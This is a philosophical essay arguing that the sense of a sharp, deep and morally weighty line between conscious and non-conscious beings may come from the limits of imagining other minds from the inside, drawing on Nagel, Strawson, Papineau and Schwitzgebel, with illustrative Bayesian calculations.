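# Debunking the sense of a deep divide between conscious and non-conscious beings

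## What the sense of a deep divide is, and how it could be debunked

The sense of a deep divide between conscious and non-conscious beings is the conviction that a being either has an inner life or has none, that this difference is among the most basic in nature, and that much of morality depends on it. Philosophers who agree on little else about the mind often share this conviction. It might be correct. But people might also feel it whether or not it was correct, because of how they imagine, think about and care for other beings. A debunking argument is an argument for this second possibility.

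The British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates this conviction with an example in *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995). He supposes that we are studying a creature very unlike ourselves, perhaps an insect or a being from another planet, and that we know all the facts about its behaviour and nervous system. The creature wriggles vigorously, apparently in response to an injury. Is it conscious and in great pain, or is it like a machine that feels nothing? Parfit imagines how a behaviourist, who thinks that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour, would reply. The behaviourist says the question is merely verbal, because these are two ways of describing the same state of affairs. Parfit responds, "That I find incredible." He thinks the two descriptions refer to quite different possibilities.

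A question is merely verbal, in roughly Parfit's sense, if all we have left to decide is how to use our words. Suppose I replace half the components of my audio system and ask whether I still have the same system. I already know which parts I took out and which I put in, so there is nothing left to find out about the equipment. I only have to choose how to use the words "same system". Most people will happily accept this about an audio system, but hardly anyone will accept it about the wriggling creature.

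Parfit does not argue for his reaction in that passage. He uses the creature as a contrast, since the essay is mainly meant to show that questions about personal identity can be verbal in just this way. He grants that people find that hard to believe too, but thinks they are wrong to resist it. He therefore explains away one conviction and keeps another of much the same kind. He also suspects that many people have inconsistent beliefs about consciousness, accepting one view on reflection but still thinking and feeling, at a level closer to their emotions, as if another were true.

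A year earlier, in *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson had called the line between experiencing beings and the rest arguably "the most important theoretical line to be drawn in the whole of reality", and one of supreme moral importance. He thinks the line is sharp, even if nobody can say where it runs among viruses, amoebas, grubs and insects. The faintest and most rudimentary experience is still an experience, Strawson says, just as any number above zero is positive and any object that emits any photons is a source of light.

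Strawson wrote this as a materialist who took all beings with minds to be physical, so people who don't believe in souls can hold this conviction too. He draws a sharp line only at experience, not at the "mental" more broadly. He thinks there may be no single right answer to whether a desert ant's navigation counts as mental activity, and that it doesn't much matter.

### The terms

"Consciousness" here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, which is narrower than being awake or being aware of oneself. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), which says that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. There is presumably something it is like to be a dog with a sore paw and nothing it is like to be a stone. A conscious being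 need not be having an experience at every moment, since people in dreamless sleep still qualify. Strawson therefore counts any being that currently has all the equipment needed for experience.

Nagel adds that the reductive analyses of mind of the time, including those that define mental states by what they do, were all logically compatible with the absence of experience. Philosophers illustrate this idea with the zombie, an imagined being that functions like a human but has no experience. A zombie that burns its hand pulls it away, swears and looks for cold water, but feels nothing.

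What people make of zombies, and of Parfit's creature, depends a good deal on which general view of consciousness they hold.

Dualism is the view that consciousness is a fundamental property in addition to the physical ones. On this view, the scientists who know everything about the creature's nervous system may still be missing a fact.

Physicalism is the view that consciousness is nothing over and above physical or functional properties. If the creature is in pain, its pain consists in some of the facts that the scientists already have. Geoffrey Lee's *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness* (2012) describes one version, reductive materialism, as the view that consciousness has a complex definition in non-psychological terms, though perhaps not one that anybody could reach by reflection. A physicalist can therefore say that the question about the creature has a true answer,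 and that the scientists don't know it because they don't know which physical facts amount to pain. It is harder for a physicalist to explain why that answer should matter so much. Lee thinks many reductive materialists would still side with Parfit.

Illusionism is the view that consciousness, as introspection presents it, does not exist but only seems to. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* explains that some illusionists deny that consciousness exists, while others accept that it exists but say it is radically unlike what introspection suggests. Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, attacks the stronger view, on which there is nothing it is like, in the usual sense of the words, to feel sad or to smell lavender. If strong illusionism is true, every being is on the non-conscious side of the divide. Balog thinks this would be a practical as well as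 a theoretical problem, because it would undermine illusionists' own moral concerns.

A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. A child matters even if no one wants anything from her, unlike a car, which matters because its owner wants it to run. Some writers use the term "moral standing" instead, or call such a being a "moral patient". To guide a funder's long-term giving, Muehlhauser (2017) investigated which kinds of being merit moral concern in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*. The report focused on consciousness because it is a commonly endorsed criterion for such concern.

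Sentientism is the theory that moral status depends on consciousness, or on some particular kind of it. Godfrey-Smith (2023) distinguishes two versions in *Boundaries of Consideration*. On broad sentientism, a being's interests deserve moral consideration if and only if it can feel anything at all. On narrow sentientism, it must be able to feel pleasure and pain. If a creature saw colours and heard sounds but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant, its interests would count only on the broad version.

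Some philosophers reject both. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda lists views that base moral standing on certain kinds of desire or agency that a being could have without being conscious.

### Three claims in one feeling

Strawson's passage contains at least three separate claims, and it helps to have a name for each.

- The sharpness claim: every being is either definitely conscious or definitely not.
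- The depth claim: the difference between conscious and non-conscious beings is one of the most fundamental in nature.
- The moral-weight claim: whether a being is conscious makes a very large difference to how it should be treated.

Together they make up what the rest of the discussion will call the divide intuition.

Denying the sharpness claim means accepting borderline cases, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that a being is conscious. For example, a man can have an amount of hair that makes him neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting the hairs won't settle the matter. Such vagueness is different from ignorance. Strawson accepts that we may never know where consciousness begins, but thinks there is a fact about it. Philosophers also take the opposite view seriously. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, bases an argument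 on the assumption that consciousness is vague at its boundaries.

Strawson's own definition also raises a small difficulty. A being counts as an experiencing being if it is now capable of experience given suitable stimulation, and he admits that this raises the question "Capable given what?" Suppose the brain of a patient in a coma could support experience again after a drug, after surgery, or after a year of regrowth. Somewhere along that list it becomes unclear whether the patient has the equipment for experience now. So there could be borderline cases of experiencing beings even if no experience is itself borderline. Strawson treats this as a matter of detail, which seems fair, since such cases don't show that an experience can be borderline.

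Lee explains the depth claim through the idea of a natural property, one that marks a real similarity between things regardless of how we group them. Being made of gold is a natural property, whereas being in my left-hand drawer is not, or is much less so. People who feel that consciousness is deep feel that being conscious is even more natural than being made of gold. They feel that a description of our region of the universe that left out consciousness would leave out one of the main things in it.

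A deep divide is not the same as one that is hard to explain, though the two are easy to confuse. As Lee points out, someone could think that we will never understand how a brain gives rise to experience and also think that, from a cosmic point of view, experience is nothing special. The puzzle would then reflect our limits. Someone else could think there is no such puzzle and still agree with Strawson about the importance of the divide.

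Dualism makes the depth claim easy to defend because it treats consciousness, or some more specific kind of experience, as one of the basic ingredients of reality. Panpsychism, roughly the view that experience is already present in the basic constituents of matter, also makes the claim easy to defend, but it leaves less clear what would count as non-conscious. In *Panpsychism?*, Strawson defended his earlier argument that physicalism, properly understood, leads to panpsychism.

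Any of the three claims can hold without the others, though they feel like a single thought. For example, the difference between coins that weigh more than five grams and coins that don't is very sharp, but it doesn't matter to physics or ethics. The difference between conscious and non-conscious beings might be like this if consciousness depended on one molecular switch and conscious and non-conscious brains hardly differed otherwise.

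A divide can be sharp and deep without mattering morally. Positive and negative charge differ in both ways, but nobody thinks we owe more to protons than to electrons. Similarly, a dualist could hold that consciousness is a fundamental feature of the world but that moral status comes from having desires, conscious or not. A divide can also be deep without being sharp. Living things seem to form a fairly deep category because they share machinery for copying and repairing themselves, but biologists can still disagree about whether viruses are alive.

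A distinction can matter morally without being fundamental or sharp. It matters a great deal whether you promised to collect a friend from hospital, but the difference between promising and not promising is hardly one of the fundamental divisions of reality. It also has borderline cases, since a mumbled "I'll try" is sometimes neither clearly a promise nor clearly not one.

People may still believe one of the claims because they believe another. Lee suggests that we ordinarily base the moral-weight claim on the depth claim. We don't think a zombie's pain is bad in the way that real pain is, and if asked why, we would naturally answer that it is nothing like real pain. If Lee is right, anyone who gives up the depth claim also loses the usual reason for the moral-weight claim, and will have to find another reason or hold the claim with less confidence.

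But although people would justify the two claims in that order, the causes could run in reverse. Perhaps we first care about creatures that seem to suffer, and caring about them then makes the divide between them and other things seem deep.

### How a debunking argument works

A driver believes that her tank is half full because the fuel gauge reads half full. A passenger then mentions that the needle jammed in that position last month. The driver now knows that the gauge would have read half full however much fuel was in the tank, so its reading was never a reason to believe anything about the fuel level. She still has no evidence about whether the tank is half full.

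A debunking argument makes the same move against a belief:

1. A process, P, causes people to hold the belief.
2. P would have caused them to hold it even if it were false.
3. So the fact that people hold the belief gives it little support.

For the divide intuition, P might be the way people try to imagine other minds from the inside, or the concepts they use for their own experiences, or the way sympathy works. Premise 1 is then a claim in psychology. Most of the philosophical work goes into premise 2, and it is clearer with some simple probability. In Bayesian terms, how far a piece of evidence should move someone depends on a likelihood ratio, which here is

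P(belief if true) / P(belief if false)

The numerator is the probability that people would hold the belief if it were true, and the denominator is the probability that they would hold it if it were false. The odds that the belief is true after taking the evidence into account equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Premise 2 is in effect the claim that the ratio is close to 1, in which case the evidence barely changes the odds.

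Suppose someone starts out at even odds on the depth claim. She thinks people would be 90 per cent likely to feel a deep divide if there were one, and only 10 per cent likely if there weren't. The ratio of these likelihoods is 9, so when she notices that people do feel a divide, she should become 90 per cent confident that it exists. Then a psychologist convinces her that people would be 90 per cent likely to feel it in either case. The ratio drops to 1 and she is back at 50 per cent. If the psychologist only persuades her to raise the second figure to 75 per cent, the ratio is 1.2 and she ends up at about 55 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones. But they show that debunking comes in degrees, and that a process that explains only part of a feeling removes only part of its force as evidence.

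If the same process produces the sense of a deep divide in everyone who has it, then another person's report of it, like a second look at a jammed gauge, adds about nothing to the evidence that the divide is real, however many people share the feeling.

Premise 2 is odd when applied to some philosophical claims. Many philosophers think that if a basic moral principle is true, it could not have been false, and many say the same about claims of the form "pain just is such-and-such a brain state". If they are right, asking what we would have believed if such a true claim had been false means asking about an impossible situation. The likelihood ratio avoids some of this trouble, because a person who doesn't know whether the depth claim is true can still ask how strongly each answer would lead her to expect the feeling, even if the right answer could not have been otherwise.

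A causal explanation of a belief is not enough to debunk it. My belief that there is a table in front of me has a complete causal explanation, involving light, retinas and the visual cortex, but this doesn't undermine the belief, because the table is part of the explanation. Premise 2 requires an explanation that doesn't depend on the belief being true.

Someone who trusts the divide intuition can defend it by saying that each of us is directly acquainted with our own experience, and that this acquaintance shows us how unlike everything else experience is. If so, the depth of the divide is part of why people believe in it, and the ratio is well above 1. One of the main points in dispute is whether acquaintance can show us anything like this.

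If the debunking argument succeeds, it removes a reason to believe in the divide. Someone who was 50 per cent confident in the divide before treating the sense of it as evidence goes back to 50 per cent, and someone who started at 20 or 80 goes back to that figure. To gain a reason to think the divide is unreal, they would need a direct argument against it. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda mentions one kind, from philosophers who argue that some forms of physicalism fit badly with giving special moral importance to the difference between consciousness and its absence.

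Independent evidence could also restore the belief. A receipt for twenty litres of petrol bought this morning would give the driver some evidence, since the jammed needle had no influence on it, but a logbook entry copied from the gauge would give her none. Evidence for the depth claim must also be checked for independence. A scientific theory on which all conscious brains share some striking property that nothing else has would be independent evidence, like the receipt. A philosophical argument whose key premise seems obvious only because of P would be more like the logbook entry.

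Debunking the sense of a deep divide does not require doubting that we are conscious. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda lists, among issues that may deserve more attention, debunking arguments that start from explanations of our judgments about consciousness in general. The most ambitious of these would cast doubt on the belief that we are conscious at all, and so would favour illusionism. But I can be certain that my toothache hurts and still wonder whether the line between me and a lobster is sharp, or deep, or as important as it feels. Each of these three claims will need its own debunking, unless people hold one only because they hold another. An account of why consciousness seems all-or-nothing might explain very well why people think the line is sharp without explaining why they think it is morally important.

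How much confidence a person would lose in the depth claim if the feeling were debunked depends on what other support she has for the claim. A dualist with a separate argument for dualism can stop relying on the feeling and keep most of her confidence. In his passage, Parfit offers only his incredulity. Strawson's basic idea is that experience is what makes a being a mental one, and he says he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument".

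## Trying to imagine being a creature on the borderline

Since Parfit and Strawson both rely on intuition here, it matters where those intuitions come from. They may come from the way people imagine other minds. Someone who wonders whether a lobster feels anything as it goes into the pot will probably try to put herself in its place. If that exercise can only end in "it feels something" or "it feels nothing", she will end up believing in a sharp line whether or not there is one.

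Whether the exercise is limited in this way depends on what putting oneself in a lobster's place involves. Nagel gave an account of this in 1974.

### Two ways to imagine a headache

In the eleventh footnote of *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel says that we can imagine something perceptually, sympathetically or symbolically. He leaves symbolic imagination unexplained, though presumably it covers cases like thinking about a thousand-sided figure, where we follow a description and picture nothing much. He defines the other two roughly as follows:

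- Perceptual imagination produces in us a conscious state similar to actually perceiving the thing.
- Sympathetic imagination produces in us a conscious state similar to the thing itself.

Suppose a friend has a migraine. I can imagine it perceptually, by picturing her in a dark room with a hand over her eyes, or sympathetically, by summoning up something faintly like a throbbing head. The sympathetic method is what people usually mean by imagining an experience from the inside. Despite its name, it doesn't require kindness, and a skilled torturer may be very good at it. It works only for mental states, because nothing I can summon up in myself resembles a physical object such as a teapot.

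Nagel introduced the distinction to deal with a different puzzle. He thought that an experience and its brain state might be necessarily linked, so that neither could occur without the other. But it seems that a pain could occur without any particular brain state. His explanation is that when we try to imagine this, we sympathetically imagine the pain and perceptually imagine a brain without that state. These two acts don't interfere with each other, so the combination would seem possible even if the pain and the brain state could never occur separately.

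Doggett and Stoljar call this the Footnote Eleven View in *Does Nagel's Footnote Eleven Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, and say that Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin later elaborated and defended it. It is itself a debunking argument, since facts about imagination explain why the link seems breakable without giving us any reason to think it is.

The footnote ends with a second example. Someone might treat sympathetic imagination as if it worked like perceptual imagination. When she tries to imagine another person's pain, she finds only a pain-like state of her own, so it seems to her that she can't imagine anyone else's experience. Nagel thinks this mistake produces solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. In both examples, people mistake a feature of their imagining for a feature of minds, and they might be doing the same when they find borderline consciousness impossible.

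### From the lobster to a sharp line

The argument that they are doing so goes like this:

1. To judge whether a lobster has an inner life, we try to imagine being it.
2. To imagine being it, we have to produce in ourselves something like an experience it might have.
3. The attempt yields either an experience or nothing.
4. If it yields an experience, however dim, we have imagined a creature that is definitely conscious.
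5. If it yields nothing, we take the lobster to have no inner life.
6. So we reach one of two verdicts, whatever the lobster is like.

Suppose the lobster is a borderline case, and you try to imagine being one. You might start with cold water, mud and heavy claws, but you would mostly be imagining yourself in a lobster's body. Nagel had the same trouble with bats. When he imagined having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, he learned at most what it would be like for him to behave like a bat.

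You might try to imagine being a borderline creature, perhaps a lobster, by taking things away from your own experience. You remove words, memories, colours and any sense of the future, until you are left with a vague pressure and perhaps a slight unpleasantness. That is still an experience. You can make it fainter, but as long as something is there, you are imagining a conscious creature. If you remove that too, you are no longer imagining the creature from the inside, only picturing it from the outside.

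A hazy experience is easy to mistake for a borderline one. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, points out that you can picture a speckled hen without picturing any definite number of speckles. You are still definitely picturing something, even though what you picture is indefinite. Likewise, if you wake from an anaesthetic with no idea where you are but are having a stream of confused experiences, you are definitely conscious.

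The claim that imagining an experience requires having something like it is open to dispute. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Unlimited Imagination* grants that we can't have experiences like a bat's, but asks why it should follow that we can't imagine them. Perhaps we can form an idea of another creature's experience from descriptions and comparisons, without having anything like that experience ourselves. If so, we can presumably form an idea of a borderline case too. But people who call borderline cases inconceivable usually understand the description "neither definitely conscious nor definitely not". They object that they can't get any sense of what such a state would be like, and they seem to want to imagine it from the inside.

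### How much of this is in print

The six steps are a reconstruction from several authors. Nagel gives the account of imagining but doesn't apply it to borderline cases. The philosopher David Papineau comes closest to applying it to them in a book review, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Michael Tye argues that we can't conceive of a borderline case of consciousness, and that the best explanation is that consciousness has no borderline cases. But any complicated physical state that might amount to consciousness in an animal does have them. Tye concludes that a basic form of consciousness must already be present in the simplest physical particles, so no line between conscious and non-conscious matter is needed at that level. Our inability to conceive of a borderline case is limited support for such a strong conclusion.

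Papineau draws on Nagel's footnote in his response. If imagining a state from the inside means being in a state that resembles it, then imagining a borderline conscious state would presumably mean being in a state that was only borderline conscious. Our attempts would then "at best be borderline successful", even if the world contained plenty of borderline cases, so it would be no surprise that we could never imagine a clear example.

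This differs slightly from the claim that the attempt yields either an experience or nothing. On Papineau's account, you might produce a borderline state in yourself but fail to get a definite hold on it. The debunking argument works either way, because it only requires that people end up with nothing they can recognise as a borderline case. It is therefore safer to read the third step as making that weaker claim.

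Schwitzgebel thinks the fault lies in the demand to imagine a borderline state, which he considers paradoxical. In a blog post, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), he says that as soon as you try to imagine what such a state is like, you seem to imagine some experience or other, and so are no longer imagining a borderline case. Asking what it would be like invites a definite answer about a state that has no definite "what it is like", so anyone who gave one would show that she had imagined the wrong thing. In a later article, he accepts that in one sense nobody can imagine or remember borderline consciousness, but argues that this is too high a standard for deciding what is conceivable.

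If any of these diagnoses is right, a good deal of philosophy has rested on a quirk of imagination. Schwitzgebel lists Strawson, John Searle and David Chalmers among the philosophers who reject borderline cases, often because they find them inconceivable. He adds that Philip Goff, like Tye, took the inconceivability seriously enough to prefer panpsychism.

The psychological steps have less published support. Papineau and Schwitzgebel both explain why a philosopher who tries to imagine a borderline case will fail. Neither claims that people ordinarily decide whether lobsters are conscious by trying to imagine being one, or that they treat a failed attempt as a sign that the lobster isn't conscious. These claims in the first and fifth steps are conjectures, and so is most of what follows about empathy.

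### From imagining to caring

So far the argument applies only to the sharpness claim. Empathy might extend it to the moral-weight claim.

*The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) describes empathy for others as imagining what they feel. If this is right, empathy depends on the same attempt to imagine a creature's experience, which either succeeds or yields nothing. When I succeed in imagining how the boiling water feels to the lobster, I wince and want to lift it out, but when I can't imagine it feeling anything, I feel no concern. I therefore begin to care at the point where I begin to imagine an experience, which could make the line between conscious and non-conscious beings look like the line between what matters and what doesn't.

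This explains why we might feel some concern on one side of the line and none on the other, but not why the difference would be very large, which is the moral-weight claim. A lobster with barely any experience might deserve barely any concern, in which case crossing the line would hardly matter.

Nagel remarks that our own experience provides the basic material for our imagination, which might explain why people find it hard to give a creature a tiny amount of sympathy. When I imagine a lobster being scalded, I have only human scalds to draw on. So if I imagine the lobster feeling anything at all, I imagine it feeling something rather like what I would feel, and my concern jumps from nothing to quite a lot. Nagel doesn't offer this explanation himself, and it is speculative.

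Imagining a creature's experience is at most a common way to come to care about it. A torturer imagines his victim's pain and doesn't want it to stop, while some donors give large sums to charity because of a table of mortality rates, without imagining anyone. So we shouldn't expect this explanation to cover everyone who holds the moral-weight claim.

Persson and Savulescu defend empathy against critics, but concede that we spontaneously empathise more with people close to us and can't empathise with large numbers of people. They think reason can partly correct this, because we can choose what to imagine. I can make myself think about a stranger in a distant famine, but this seems less helpful with a lobster on the borderline of consciousness. Trying harder might make me imagine a more vivid experience, or make me more certain that I'm getting nowhere, but neither would give me a better picture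 of a borderline case.

The connection between imagination and morality is central to the work of the philosopher Luke Roelofs. In a profile on the website Sentientism, they say that "a secular morality has to come from the systematisation of empathy", and they describe empathy as a way of understanding sentient beings. Their author page at the Prindle Institute lists a book in progress, *Empathic Reason*, on the ethical significance of imagination.

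These remarks suggest a defence of the moral-weight claim. If empathy is a way of understanding sentient beings, then our inability to empathise with a stone is a sign that empathy is working properly. Schwitzgebel also lists Roelofs among those who reject borderline cases. So one can consistently hold both that moral concern comes from imagining others from the inside and that the divide is real.

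The disagreement is partly about what imagination can tell us. The Point's *Imagination Advocacy*, an essay about using art to win sympathy for animals, asks whether an appeal to moral imagination merely shapes our feelings or can give us insight into how things are. I think the answer could differ from case to case. If I imagine my friend's migraines badly, she can correct me, and over the years I may become quite good at imagining them. But nothing corrects my attempts to imagine being a lobster. So Roelofs could be right about empathy among people, and the debunker could be right about empathy with creatures on the borderline.

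### Imagining being unconscious

Being unconscious is another state that nobody can imagine from the inside. If you try, you will probably imagine darkness, silence or a sense of floating, all of which are experiences. To put yourself in a state that resembled dreamless sleep, you would have to fall into it, and then you wouldn't be imagining anything. Yet nobody concludes from this that dreamless sleep is impossible.

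In a 2018 essay on alien subjectivity, published in *Blockheads!*, a collection on the work of the philosopher Ned Block, Lee compares our inability to conceive of unconsciousness from the inside with our inability to conceive of indeterminate consciousness that way. He suggests that if the first is no evidence that unconsciousness can't happen, the second may be no evidence that indeterminate consciousness can't. He thinks both failures probably have more to do with this kind of imagining than with consciousness.

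This seems to me the best short argument against relying on the failure to imagine being a borderline creature. It needs only one clear case where the same test gives the wrong answer, and most of us provide one every night. It doesn't require a theory of how people judge lobsters.

The parallel with unconsciousness has limits, though. We have other evidence that unconsciousness occurs. After surgery, for example, the clock has moved on and the people who were in the room tell us that we didn't respond. We have no comparable evidence that anyone has been borderline conscious. So the parallel removes one reason to believe in a sharp line, but it doesn't show that the line is blurred.

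A defender of the sharp line might also say that we can conceive of unconsciousness from the outside, by picturing someone lying still and adding that the person feels nothing. The defender might then challenge us to do the same for a borderline case.

Papineau thinks we can imagine a borderline case of consciousness. If consciousness consists in some brain state with blurred edges, then anyone who thinks about a brain at the edge has thought about a borderline case, whether she realises it or not. Tye will say that this doesn't count because our concept of consciousness is sharp. In reply, Papineau compares the concept of consciousness with the concept of life. Many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought a thing either has a vital force or doesn't. Now that we no longer believe in vital forces, we readily count viruses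 as borderline. Perhaps we think consciousness is sharp because we still half believe in some extra non-physical ingredient.

Tye rejects the comparison with life. We could accept that there is no vital force, but he thinks a similar change in our concept of consciousness would absurdly imply that nobody had ever felt anything. Papineau replies that experience could be real even if we had mistakenly associated it with something non-physical. He seems right, since people in the nineteenth century were alive even though they were wrong about what life was.

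But half-buried dualism and the limits of imagination are different explanations of the same conviction. If dualism fully explained it, we would expect the conviction to fade in people who had thoroughly absorbed physicalism. It doesn't seem to have faded in Strawson, who called himself a materialist and held that the line between conscious and non-conscious beings was sharp. This slightly favours the second explanation, since the limits of imagination don't change when someone changes her theory. But the evidence is weak, because a person can reject dualism in her philosophical work and still be influenced by it elsewhere. Both explanations may be partly right.

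### How much the failure should count

A likelihood ratio again helps show how much depends on the debunking account. The hypothesis is now that there is a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious beings, and the evidence is that people fail when they try to imagine a borderline case.

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose someone begins with a probability of 0.5 for a sharp line, and thinks that if there is one, people will fail to imagine a borderline case with probability 0.95. She is also convinced by the debunking account, so she thinks they would fail just as often without a sharp line. Because the two likelihoods are equal, learning that people do fail leaves her at 0.5. If she instead puts the probability of failure without a sharp line at 0.6, she ends up at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.6), or about 0.61.

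The figure of 0.6 could come from uncertainty about the debunking account. Suppose there is no sharp line, and she expects people to fail 95 per cent of the time if the account is right. If it is wrong, she expects them to fail only 25 per cent of the time, because some of them should be able to find a borderline case. If she gives the account a 50 per cent chance, the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.6.

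| Her confidence in the debunking account | Probability of failure if there is no sharp line | Her resulting confidence in a sharp line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

So even a half-convincing account removes most of the support. The result also depends on the starting probability. A physicalist who thought that consciousness depended on brain properties that come in degrees, and so initially gave the sharp line only a 0.1 chance, would raise that to about 0.15 on likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.6.

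### Perhaps imagination is all-or-nothing because experience is

An imagined pain is itself an experience, or something very like one. If all experiences are either definitely there or definitely not, so are our imaginings. On this view, the debunker has the explanation backwards. The sharpness of consciousness explains why we can't imagine a borderline case, much as Tye says, and our failure to imagine one is a good clue that consciousness is sharp.

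This could be true, but our failure to imagine a borderline experience is evidence for a sharp line only if we would be less likely to fail without one. Papineau's argument suggests that we wouldn't be, because even if borderline experiences existed, we would still never manage a definite act of imagining one. Schwitzgebel's point about the paradoxical demand supports the same conclusion for a different reason.

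When we try to imagine being a lobster, the experiences we produce are also those of a wide-awake adult human. Such experiences might always be well clear of the borderline, whatever we try to imagine. The lobster could still be a borderline case, just as a photograph could contain grey even if a fax machine that prints every dot either black or white produces a copy with none.

The defender might reply that we can test a fax machine by feeding it a grey photograph, but we have no known borderline mind to test our imagination on. This is fair, so the debunker can't demonstrate that our imagination would mislead us about borderline minds. She can only say that nobody has shown it wouldn't, and that it does mislead us about unconsciousness. The defender could still be right, which is why a second likelihood of 0.6 may be more reasonable than 0.95.

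### A sharp line needn't feel deep

Even if everything so far is right, it mainly explains why people think the line between conscious and non-conscious beings is sharp. A sharp line can be trivial, like the one between coins above and below five grams.

Lee thinks the divide probably seems deep at least partly because it feels sharp. That is plausible. If a lobster could be slightly more or less of a conscious being, as a village can be slightly more or less of a town, we would probably find it harder to think of consciousness as lighting up one part of nature and leaving the rest dark. But nobody finds the line between the coins deep, so there must be another factor.

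Nagel's distinction suggests why conscious and non-conscious beings seem so deeply divided, though he doesn't use it for this purpose. When I compare a gold ring with a brass one, I picture both in the same way, and they differ in familiar respects such as colour and weight. When I compare a conscious lobster with a non-conscious one, I may picture the same shell and claws for both, then add something to the first that I imagine from the inside. This addition doesn't belong on any scale with shells and claws, so the two lobsters will seem to differ in kind, however small the real difference is.

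This suggestion fits part of the pattern. The difference between smelling coffee and hearing a trumpet, both of which we can imagine from the inside, feels much smaller than the difference between smelling coffee and having no experience at all. But people who think the divide is real would predict the same thing. The debunking account therefore explains the sharpness claim well, while its explanation of the depth claim is possible but unsupported. Someone who accepted the account could reasonably drop the sharpness claim and keep the depth claim.

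### Nobody can imagine being a bat, but most people think bats are conscious

The argument began with the claim that we judge whether creatures are conscious by trying to imagine being them. This doesn't fit Nagel's own example. He assumes that bats have experiences because they are mammals and there is no more reason to doubt it of them than of mice or whales. He also says that nobody can imagine what their sonar is like. If failing to imagine an experience led us to conclude that it didn't exist, we would all think that bats experience nothing when they use sonar.

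Nagel says we attribute general types of experience to animals based on their structure and behaviour. We think bats feel some kind of pain, fear, hunger and lust, and that their sonar is a form of three-dimensional forward perception. Similarly, he can't grasp what experience is like for someone deaf and blind from birth, but he doesn't doubt that it is like something. A Martian who couldn't imagine our experiences would be wrong, he says, to conclude that there was nothing precise it was like to be us.

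Nagel observes that people gradually lose faith that animals have experiences as they consider animals further removed from mammals, which is why he chose bats over wasps or flounders. A process with only two outputs wouldn't obviously produce a gradual decline.

I think this objection succeeds against the first step as it stands. The debunker should retreat to the weaker claim that we may decide what to believe about a lobster from its nerves and behaviour, but we understand the possible answers by trying to imagine being one. A cook who is 60 per cent confident that lobsters feel pain is 40 per cent confident that they don't. Reading about lobster nerves might change these numbers, but it won't add a third possibility. On this view, the gradual decline that Nagel describes is in people's confidence that the animal is conscious, and they can still think that it must either be conscious or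 not.

Nagel gives this weaker claim some support when he says we are at present "completely unequipped" to think about the subjective character of experience without relying on imagination. If he is right, anyone who asks what it is like to be a lobster is already relying on imagination, even if she gets her answer from a textbook.

The claim is harder to test in this form, because how people understand a question is harder to observe than how they answer it. But it still has some testable consequences. If it is true, people who are bad at imagining experiences from the inside should feel less sure than others that there are no borderline cases. People who have just tried to imagine being a lobster should also feel surer of this than people who have just read a list of a lobster's reflexes. Experiments on how people attribute experience to the dead, robots and companies are relevant to part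 of the claim.

### Imagination might be the only guide we have

With most vague words, we don't need to imagine anything from the inside. Lee notes that we know how baldness depends on hair, and that part of understanding the word "bald" is hesitating over borderline cases. But we could know every physical fact about a borderline creature and still hold a wide range of opinions about whether it was conscious. So if consciousness is vague, Lee thinks its vagueness is very unusual.

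The defender can reasonably object to this. We can't identify borderline cases from the outside, and now the debunker tells us not to trust our attempts to imagine being one. But imagination is how we get any idea of another creature's experience. If we can't trust it for lobsters, it isn't clear why we can trust it for a crying child.

Part of the answer is that imagining from the inside can be a good guide to what a child's pain is like even if it is a bad guide to whether there are borderline cases. The child's crying, her injury and her similarity to us also support the belief that she is in pain, and she can tell us about it later.

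We may also be able to do better. Nagel ended his 1974 paper by proposing an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that creatures incapable of having them could understand. He thought the structure of perception might be a good place to start, and that comparisons like "red is like the sound of a trumpet" were of little use. In a later comment in *Animal Sentience*, Nagel complained that a critic had seriously misrepresented him by saying he thought bat experience was completely unknowable. He said the discoveries of Donald Griffin and others about the experiences of bats were precisely the kind of results he had envisaged.

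It isn't clear how much an objective phenomenology would help with the borderline. We can study bat sonar to learn how finely a bat distinguishes distances and textures, but that doesn't by itself establish that the bat experiences them. An objective phenomenology might eventually let us identify creatures with some of the structural features of our experience and not others. We could then describe an in-between creature without having to imagine being one, but whether its consciousness was also in between would still depend on which features matter for consciousness.

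How much we should trust imagination seems to depend mostly on our view of consciousness. Lee argues that if consciousness is a complex physical property, introspection doesn't reveal its structure. An outside observer who knew that structure could be better placed to say what consciousness is, even if that observer had no experiences. We might reasonably trust our introspective convictions until we learned more, but we should then expect them to survive a check from the outside. A physicalist who accepts this has little reason to think that imagination could show whether the line between conscious and non-conscious beings is sharp.

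A dualist may think that having a toothache shows her everything important about what pain is. If so, she can give more weight to the failure to imagine a borderline case. But she can't then use the sharp line as an independent argument against physicalism, because a physicalist has no reason to trust the imagining it rests on.

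## Experiments on how people attribute experience to the dead, to robots and to companies

So far, the evidence about imagination has come mostly from philosophers' reports of trying to imagine being bats or borderline creatures. A debunking argument also requires that imagination work the same way in other people and affect what they believe. Beliefs about death are a good test, because most people have some view about whether the dead still think and feel, and nobody can imagine from the inside having no experience at all.

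### A dead man who still thinks

In *Intuitive Conceptions of Dead Agents' Minds*, the psychologist Jesse Bering (2002) proposed that people attribute to the dead whatever mental states they can't imagine being without. Everyone knows what it is like not to be hungry, and anyone can get some idea of blindness by shutting their eyes, but nobody remembers having no thoughts. So when people imagine being dead, they can remove hunger and sight, but some thought and feeling remains, and they attribute it to the dead person.

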